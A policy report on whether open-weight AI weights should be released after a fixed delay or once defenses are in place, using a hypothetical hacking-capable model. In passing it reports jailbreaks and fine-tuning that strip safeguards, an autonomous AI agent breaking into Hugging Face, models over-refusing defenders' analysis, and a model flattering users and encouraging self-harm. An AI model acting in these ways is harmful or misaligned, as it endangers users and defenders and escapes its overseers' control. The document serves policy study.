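# Fixed Delays and Defense Milestones as Conditions for Releasing Open-Weight AI Models

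## Why developers hold back weights, and two rules for ending the wait

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights on the day they announce a model. Others never publish them and instead sell access through an app or an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. A developer can also run the model as a closed service at first and publish the weights later, either after a fixed period or when the world's defenses against misuse are strong enough.

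In an early case of delayed weights, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smaller versions. It published the largest version's weights 264 days after announcing the model, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of the harms and benefits of withholding. On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but put off publishing its weights for two weeks because the model had become so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on August 28 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's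 *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

### What a developer gives up on release

During closed deployment, people can use a model only through services its developer controls. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can watch for misuse, including by running classifiers, programs that flag signs of an attack plan or a weapon recipe, on each request and answer. The developer can also check who holds each account and ban people by closing theirs. Once the weights are public, users can run the model on their own machines without an account, and the developer can no longer monitor or ban them.

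Open-weight models are harder to fix after release. Users regularly find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. In a closed service, the developer can add a filter or swap in a retrained model, and every customer has the fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who means harm has good reason to keep the old one. That person can also undo protections that worked on release day. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user can trivially switch off a filter that ships alongside the weights. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples, can remove refusals built into the weights themselves. Researchers have built models that withstand thousands of steps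 of such training, but running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights and over 3 million downloads a month, which the company could not recall. Hosting sites can take down a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can still pass it on. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, which other people had compressed to run on smaller machines.

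*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of Concordia AI and Z.ai, describes release as going in one direction. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. This asymmetry is the main argument for waiting when in doubt. Keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety, however, because users do get past hosted safeguards and a thief could copy the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

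### What could make a later release safer

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical model called Larkspur as an example. Larkspur finds flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks on them, and it gives laboratory advice good enough to help someone trying to make a dangerous virus. Its developer opens it to paying customers on March 1, 2027 and would like to publish the weights later.

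The Larkspur weights that the developer could publish in March 2028 are the same ones it could have published a year earlier, and they would be just as useful to a criminal. The later release is therefore safer only if the world's defenses have improved or attackers already have the capabilities they would get from Larkspur.

If software maintainers use Larkspur during the wait to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them, criminals who later download the weights will find fewer flaws to exploit. If companies that make DNA to order start screening all their orders for dangerous sequences, Larkspur's biology advice becomes harder to act on. Anthropic tried the software approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to trusted defenders at first. A period when chosen defenders can use a model before the public can is called a defender-first window. *GLM-5.3 and the spread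 of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure counts flaws found, and attackers can still exploit a flaw until users have installed the fix.

Attackers may meanwhile get a substitute, meaning another model that gives them the same capability, however they obtain it. They might steal one or download a rival developer's. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 was similarly strong at building complete attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the gap between closed and open models at four to seven months and treats it as preparation time for defenders. Once a substitute for Larkspur is public, keeping Larkspur's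 weights private gives much less protection.

This remaining risk is usually called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines it as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, lists the six steps of the paper's method. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, examines existing defenses, looks at the evidence that releasing the weights adds risk, assesses how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainty. Because two of the steps concern defenses, Larkspur's marginal risk can change between 2027 and 2028 even though the model stays the same. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*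 (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

Marginal risk can miss the combined effect of several releases, which matters for any waiting rule. Suppose five developers in turn publish models, each slightly more useful to attackers than the one before. Each can truthfully say that its own release added little, but the total may still be large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this and adds that marginal risk is hard to estimate. Marginal risk can also fall because a substitute for Larkspur has appeared. Withholding Larkspur then no longer does much good, but hospitals and water companies are as exposed as they were.

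A developer could also use the wait to alter the model. Z.ai said it spent its two weeks testing and strengthening safeguards, but that work seems to have had little effect. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The comparison calls for some care because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. But even if the model's refusals had been strong, users could have removed them by fine-tuning once the weights were released.

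Waiting also holds back defenders. Commey mainly argues that withholding weights delays only people with no other route to the capability, who may more often be small defenders than well-funded attackers. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. When its staff asked commercial models to analyze the attack records, the models refused, apparently because their safeguards misclassified the material as an attack. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

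The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that restriction makes everyone less safe. Saxe says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes nearly the opposite view of timing and describes a "defender's window", a limited period for strengthening protections before offensive capabilities spread. Both positions depend on how quickly defenders turn access into protection, as Saxe acknowledges in writing that what matters is who adopts the capabilities, how, and how fast.

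### The two rules in words

A fixed delay is a rule that allows weight release a set time after a stated starting event. For Larkspur it could read:

> The Developer shall not release the Larkspur weights to the public until twelve months after the Starting Date, and may release them at any time after that.

The sentence is complete except for the Starting Date, which could be any of several dates. The developer might finish training Larkspur in November 2026, let a few banks test it in January, announce it in February and open it to customers in March. Real releases also happen in stages. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, customers could use it only through a paid coding plan, with the API to follow and the weights due in two weeks, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Moonshot, a Chinese company, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on the day it announced the model and released the weights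 eleven days later. Commey recommends separately recording the dates of announcement, hosted access and weight release, along with the date when a given group can put the model to use. The choice among these dates may move the release by a few months if the delay is twelve months, and can use up the whole wait if the delay is two weeks.

A defense milestone is a stated, checkable condition of the world's defenses that must hold before the developer releases the weights. One for Larkspur could read:

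> The Developer shall not release the Larkspur weights to the public until the Certifier declares in writing that (a) operators of at least 90 percent of the Listed Systems have installed fixes for every critical flaw that Larkspur found in them during closed deployment, and (b) companies filling at least 95 percent of commercial DNA orders screen every order for dangerous sequences.

The percentages, like the model, are invented. They measure coverage, the share of exposed systems, orders or users that a defense actually protects. This rule has a large gap because it doesn't name a certifier, the body that decides whether a milestone has been met. The developer knows most about Larkspur but may have a financial interest in the answer. A government agency has less at stake commercially but may be unable to see what a private hospital has installed. Someone also has to list the systems. Neither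 rule obliges the developer to publish the weights, so a company that earns more from subscriptions could satisfy either one and keep the model closed.

GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to tell the two kinds of rule apart when nobody writes them down. Axios reported a two-week delay, but Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, write that the company published the weights only once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete, which is a condition. The weights appeared fourteen days after the announcement, which fits both accounts, so an outsider cannot tell what Z.ai would have done if the evaluations had run late. The condition was also not a defense milestone in the sense used here, because it concerned Z.ai's own work and not whether anyone else had patched anything.

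### Thresholds and staged access

Two other instruments often appear in the same discussions. One is a capability threshold, which depends on what the model can do. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model and slowed the work down. Such a threshold can determine whether Larkspur's developer has to wait, but it is little help in deciding when the wait ends, because Larkspur will be no less capable next year.

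Commey calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule, because two equally capable models can require different treatment if attackers have different substitutes for them or defenders can respond at different speeds. Tse and colleagues also consider more than capability when they define a risk threshold. They weigh where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it enables against how much harm society can absorb, so the same capability can be above or below the threshold depending on society's resilience at the time of release.

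Staged access limits who may use the model. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). A developer can keep adding users for years without ever publishing the weights. Developers can easily combine staged access with either waiting rule, and a defender-first window is one form of it, but someone must still decide when to give everyone access.

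### The basic trade

A fixed delay is easy to verify. Larkspur's developer, its customers and the people defending against it can all plan around March 1, 2028. But the date doesn't depend on whether they are ready. If half the hospitals on the list are still running the old software, the developer is still allowed to publish. The delay can also be too long. If the fixes and the DNA screening are in place by July 2027, waiting another eight months keeps the weights from researchers and small security teams and protects hardly anyone.

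With the milestone, release would come in July 2027 in the good case and would wait for the hospitals in the bad case. Commey favors tying defender-first windows to concrete achievements like this, such as tested patches and help for organizations that could not otherwise install them. This requires someone to measure coverage across thousands of organizations, many of which have no duty to report it. The condition may also never be met, because some machines never get updates and a few DNA companies may refuse to screen. The delay would then become a ban that nobody voted for. A drafter can guard against this with a cap, a date by which the wait must either end or be decided again.

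Neither rule, as drafted, allows for substitutes. If a rival publishes a model as capable as Larkspur in September 2027, the developer must still wait until March under the fixed delay, or for the last hospitals under the milestone, even though withholding Larkspur would then achieve much less.

It is also unclear how much protection reaching a milestone would provide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience a separate research area, partly because preventing misuse of open-weight models is difficult. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against AI-related harms. Larkspur's certifier could truthfully report that 95 percent of DNA orders go through screening without knowing how many dangerous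 orders the screening would catch.

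## How policy proposals have framed dates and conditions

Two AI researchers proposed early versions of the defense milestone and the fixed delay. In November 2023 Sam Marks argued that a developer should publish a model's weights only once society can withstand the harm the model makes possible, however long that takes. Richard Ngo took up the idea in July 2024 but wanted the waiting period to have a fixed length. Later writers and governments have mostly taken positions between these two, and hardly any have specified a number of months or a defense that an outsider could check.

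### A condition with no deadline

In *Thoughts on open source AI*, Marks borrows from the way security researchers disclose software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the affected parties, gives them a reasonable time to fix it and may then publish the details, including working attack code. Marks would put the developer of an AI model through a similar process before it publishes the weights:

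1. **Evaluate.** Testers look for serious new harms that the model would make possible if anyone could download it. They need at least the tools that later users will have, so they may fine-tune the model, attach other software to it and combine it with the best closed model available.
2. **Disclose.** The testers or the developer report any dangerous capabilities to the government, an outside monitor or the parties at risk.
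3. **Make society robust.** The developer works with those parties until they can cope with everyone having the model. If the model writes expert phishing emails, a free and very reliable detector has to be widely available. If it can tell an amateur which DNA companies don't screen orders, those companies have to start screening or shut down.
4. **Certify.** Some body confirms that the defenses are in place.
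5. **Release.** The developer may now publish the weights. Marks would treat a developer that publishes earlier as a bad actor, perhaps by making it liable for the harm, though he is unsure about the penalty.

Marks put question marks in place of the names of the evaluator, the recipient of the disclosure and the certifier, but he did work through two extreme cases. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open-weight model, probably enabled no significant new harm, so it needed no new defenses and could be released immediately. A model that could explain how to turn rocks and air into a black hole would stay closed forever, because nobody could defend against that.

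In software disclosure, the deadline gives the affected company a reason to hurry. Marks says an AI developer should not have the right to set such a deadline. If a defense requires a decade of technological progress, the developer must wait that long. He admits that other parties could then "drag their feet forever", and suggests that the government fine companies that are too slow. He still thinks the arrangement is fair, because a developer that knows its model could cause massive harm and has no plan to prevent it should not publish the weights. He also thinks most of the defenses are worth building anyway, since somebody may one day release a dangerous model illegally.

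Marks endorsed his own proposal only about 50 percent, mainly because he doubted that evaluators, with roughly the same tools as the public and far fewer people, could foresee every new harm. An open-weight model's risk can also change after release. It might be harmless alongside today's best closed model but dangerous alongside the next one, which could come out a few months later. A certificate issued for Larkspur in July 2027 could be out of date by Christmas, and the developer could not take the weights back.

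How strict the protocol is depends on how AI develops. Marks guessed that within a few years the best models would be able to cause major catastrophes if released, and that society could not build defenses in time even with AI help. In that case, he expected the protocol to effectively ban their release. If dangerous capabilities arrived slowly, as many supporters of open models expected, developers would just evaluate their models and release them. He saw this flexibility as an advantage because people who disagree about how AI will develop could still agree on the protocol.

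### What readers objected to

One commenter on Marks's post thought the protocol would ban open releases even of models far behind the frontier. The commenter argued that nobody can show a model creates no new harms if testers may fine-tune it, attach any software to it and combine it with stronger models, and doubted that closed models would pass either. The commenter also objected that many small groups publish their own modified models, while only a company the size of Meta could afford the evaluations. A reply limited the protocol to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, and suggested a threshold based on the computing power used in training. These limits would exempt the small groups but leave the test just as open-ended.

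The same commenter pointed out that nobody has an incentive to strengthen existing systems or to certify that a model can be released. A software company that has been told of a flaw wants to fix it before the details are published. A water company that ignores Larkspur's findings has no such deadline, and its inaction keeps the weights private for longer. Marks's fines would apply to the water company but not to a certifier that never decides.

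Another commenter expected people who wanted the weights to propose fake defense plans. If the only real defense against engineered pathogens were to monitor the entire internet, which few people would accept, advocates of release would offer a weaker plan and call it sufficient. The commenter imagined them arguing that four years was surely enough to build biological defenses, then pushing for release after four years even though the defenses were clearly not in place. By then the condition would have become a fixed delay based on an optimistic forecast.

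Some harms are also much easier to cause than to prevent. One commenter gave the example of a chatbot that people fall in love with, which is probably easier to build than anything that would prevent the attachment. If the rule covers every significant new harm, a few such cases could block release permanently. Larkspur's milestone avoids this problem by naming only software fixes and DNA screening, but it would let the developer publish a model that is dangerous in another way.

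### A period of fixed length

Ngo shared some of Marks's worries. He expected attackers to gain a large advantage over defenders in the long run, partly because people can upgrade infrastructure but can't do much to make human bodies less vulnerable. But he began with a strong presumption in favor of open source because of its record in software and its usefulness for AI safety research. Open models were then a year or two behind closed ones. Ngo thought that gap was about right and saw no need for a rule yet.

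If open models seemed likely to catch up, he would require a period in which people could build the new model into their defenses, perhaps through an API, before the developer released the weights. He credited the idea to Marks but wanted the period's length to be fixed, because he thought red tape and special interests could easily bog down an open-ended process. He didn't say how long the period should be.

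Ngo's proposal has a condition for introducing the rule and a date for ending each wait. Developers may already have met the condition, at least for hacking, since AISI's estimate of four to seven months is well short of the year or two Ngo was comfortable with.

Marks and Ngo worried about different reasons a defense might be late. A firm date may help if a hospital hasn't installed a fix because its managers have other priorities. But if no vaccine exists because nobody knows how to make one, a date only determines when people lose the protection of the closed model. Larkspur raises both problems, and its developer can't release the hacking ability without the virology because both are in the same weights. A fixed period long enough for software defenses may be too short for biological ones, so the slower defense should set the length of the wait.

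### Delays that end whether or not anyone is ready

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) argues that no developer or government can keep a capability scarce for long. Training the world's best model costs more every year, but matching a given level of performance gets cheaper. Within a couple of years, a high-end gaming chip can often do what once required a world-class computing cluster. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

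Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. If she is right, the decade-long wait that Marks was willing to impose isn't really an option. Larkspur's developer could keep its weights private until 2037, but others would have built equivalent models long before then. A milestone that takes longer than the buffer would keep one company's weights private without keeping the capability from attackers.

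Toner supports limited delay. She thinks it is valuable to have a gap of months or years between private frontier models and their open equivalents, and she says her view is not far from that of people who want to delay open releases by a year or two. She doesn't propose a specific length or a release condition. She is mainly concerned with how governments and companies use the time, for example by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and helping infrastructure operators improve their security.

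Toner also suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. In 2025 she thought the evidence was clear enough to start preparing for models that help novices create known pathogens. If Larkspur's developer could see in mid-2026 that its next model would have this ability, DNA companies could start work eight months before the model opened to customers. A rule that counts only from the opening date would leave out those months. Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short, and that a new technique may suddenly make public models much better at hacking.

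### Tiers and moving thresholds

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain fully open. For a frontier model above a safety threshold but with clear scientific value, a developer might let only credentialed researchers download the weights, as some biomedical databases do with patient data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Under the proposal, a model could stay closed indefinitely if no safe form of release exists.

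Özcan and colleagues set a condition rather than a date, and it mostly concerns the model and its safeguards. They also want society to prepare, for example through better incident reporting and public education, but they don't make release depend on this. They ask for concrete, testable criteria, to be written by AI safety institutes and outside experts. The institutes would have to agree, because one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes a similar model. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 in general benchmark results reported that July. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk directly, so the comparison is only suggestive.

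Tse and colleagues' framework, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, is closer to Marks's proposal because its thresholds change with society's resilience, including its cybersecurity and DNA screening. The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a model in the green zone. In the yellow zone, it may offer the model through an API or to vetted researchers while it evaluates whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it suspends or postpones release until it has evaluated the model again. Open-weight models enter the more restrictive zones at lower levels of capability than closed models because developers lose most of their controls on release.

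Marks would match each threat with its own defense, while Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgment rather than a separate test for each factor. Under their framework, Larkspur's developer could reasonably conclude that better patching had moved the model from red to yellow, and a critic could reasonably disagree. The framework sets no patching percentage that would settle the disagreement and no date by which the developer must reassess the model. Commey calls for concrete milestones, such as tested patches, which would give a certifier more to check.

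Tse and colleagues' framework also ties the amount of testing to how far a model is behind the closed frontier, with developers running simplified evaluations on models well below it. By March 2028 Larkspur might qualify for these because its rivals had improved, even if no hospital had installed a fix. Simplified testing on that basis is safe only if defenders use the newer models to protect themselves. Marks explicitly assumes this in his hopeful scenario, in which a trusted closed model about two years ahead of the best open one monitors for attacks across the economy. Toner expects newer models to help in some cases but warns against relying on them, because the danger from a given capability doesn't go away when the frontier advances.

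### Was the alarm justified?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and defends open models, wrote in the early fall of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos, a strong hacking model, in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected open weights to speed up attacks somewhat, without a sudden jump in risk.

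In October, researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws, including some in PHP, a programming language used for websites, and in GitLab, a service for managing code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier argument but is "nervous about it". He expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and he no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for that. In a test, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser, but Lambert argues that a real attacker would have to complete several more steps before doing any harm.

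The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. A month may be too short for criminals to put a new model to use, and victims often discover break-ins late. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, because disclosing a flaw lets people start fixing it. If Lambert is right that open weights mainly speed up attacks, a delay can still postpone some of them, so his argument supports a short wait better than no wait.

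### The case against delaying public deployment

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario, raises a different objection. The author worries most about AI companies using new models to build more capable ones. If a company gives that work to a model that has bad goals or serves only a few people, the model can shape all its successors. Blocking a later model from public release may then be too late. Meanwhile, people outside the company don't know what its AI can do and can't react. The author tentatively recommends against delaying public deployment unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

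Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos is the main example. The company began using a version internally on February 24, 2026, and still hadn't released the model to the public four months later. The author thought Mythos posed little risk of global catastrophe and would have preferred a release soon after training.

This argument is much weaker against a delay that covers only weights. When Larkspur opens to customers on March 1, 2027, the public can use the same model as the company's staff. Journalists can report on what it does, defenders can use it to look for flaws, and researchers can use it in their work. Holding the weights until 2028 doesn't widen the gap between the company's internal models and its public ones. The company might build a stronger model in the meantime and keep it secret, but publishing Larkspur's weights would not reveal that model.

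Some of the drawbacks remain. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers who study a model's internal workings often need the weights. The company also keeps the power to raise prices or turn customers away, and the post lists spreading power more widely among the hoped-for benefits of public deployment. If a university or small company has no hosted service, a rule that delays its weights delays all public access.

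The objection applies fully to a defender-first window. AI Futures Notes counts access for selected partners as limited deployment, which in the author's view misses most of the benefits of a public release. If Larkspur's developer gave only banks and software companies access for six months, the public would know little about the model during that time. A rule that delays only the weights can avoid this problem by letting the developer offer the hosted model to everyone during the wait.

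Some of the author's concessions support holding back weights. Public models help rivals do AI research, which AI Futures Notes describes as plausibly the biggest downside of deployment. A company can try to block such use on its own service but not on other people's computers. The author also notes that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without inconveniencing many defenders. Users who have the weights can remove those refusals, which is a reason to keep Larkspur's virology capabilities available only through a service for longer.

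The author thinks that, for misuse in general, delaying public deployment helps in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful after that. These judgments concern delaying all public access, so a drafter can't use them to decide how long to withhold weights, but they give some reason to be wary of an indefinite delay.

### What the US government has proposed

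In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and did not call for restrictions at that time. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. In July, members of Congress introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House. By December 4, that bill had been revised, and the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act had joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

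None of these documents sets a minimum wait between hosted access and weight release.

| Proposal | Date or condition | Does it reach open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 | Neither | Yes, they are its subject |
| Executive order, June 2026 | A time limit of up to 30 days on early government access | It doesn't mention weights, but a model's hacking ability could bring it under the review |
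| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Condition: a risk assessment | Yes, the definition of a substantial modification includes releasing weights |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Condition: the government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Depends on how the bill defines the releases it covers |
| MONITOR Act | Condition: approval before release | Depends on whether publishing the weights of a model already on sale counts as a new release |
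| SAFE AI Act, draft | Condition: government safety standards | Depends on whether publishing those weights counts as a new deployment |

The 30-day period in the June White House order works very differently from a fixed delay. The director of the National Security Agency decides, partly from classified tests, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving access to other trusted partners. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer could offer just two days. The period ends when the partners get access, and the order doesn't set any delay between then and public release. The order also expressly doesn't authorize a mandatory license for publishing or distributing models.

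An earlier draft of the order had a limit of 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The final order gives no reason for choosing 30 days. A government tester might need that long to study Larkspur, but the limit has no evident connection to how quickly hospitals can install fixes.

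In practice the government has gone beyond a voluntary review. AI Futures Notes lists export controls that delayed Anthropic's Claude Fable and restrictions on the public deployment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By October the administration had a framework for such decisions but hadn't published it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it applies to open weights or what a developer has to do to satisfy it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers.

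The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring the right risk assessment at the right time. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the bill, releasing weights can be a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Larkspur's developer could not then rely entirely on the assessment it made for its hosted service. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the criteria for such modifications.

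The FRONTIER Act defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An assessor could consider better defenses, since they make such an incident less likely, but the definition doesn't require any specific ones. The bill's treatment of substitutes is unusual because it excludes the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form only if they can get it from a source other than a foundation model. If a rival's open-weight model gave the same virology advice as Larkspur, that exclusion would not apply.

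The later bills would give the government more control. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system that would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after the date in Larkspur's fixed delay.

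The June order includes work that a defense milestone could measure. The White House gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. But a developer may release its model even if none of those hospitals has installed a patch.

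## Estimating how much time a delay can buy

Anyone setting a release date for Larkspur needs to estimate when attackers will have a substitute, because withholding the weights achieves little after that. If release depends on a defense milestone instead, the same estimate shows how long defenders have to finish their work. Most estimates start from the lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

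### How AISI measured the lag

In July 2026, AISI measured the lag for hacking with two kinds of test. The simpler kind consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 called for one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

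AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models generally made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

AISI estimated the lag in months by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and comparing release dates. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. These comparisons gave the overall lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open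 models released between January and September 2025 had given a lag of 6 to 10 months, but it hasn't published those results for each model.

AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. The results also suggest that the lag is less uniform than the headline figure implies. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on one range, The Last Ones, than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models for hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the strongest closed models on long attacks.

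The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. At these prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although each attempt would probably get less far.

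AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get their best possible performance. But the ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-run company. GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will make similar jumps.

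### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the most capable closed models finished it in six or seven.

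The institutes also used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag.

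One success in ten attempts may be enough for a criminal who can easily try again, but in a real network the failed attempts might alert someone.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed a few weeks later. According to the company's own figures, which Cornelißen lists, it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, it scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading closed models, but it remained behind both at exploiting flaws. The lag had therefore disappeared for only one of Larkspur's two hacking skills. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found in October that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for any openly available model.

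### Why estimates differ

Several other groups have estimated the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates based on indexes that combine many tests, including one index for hacking. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier US models. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* summarizes a study that rated hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data on general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

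| Source | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
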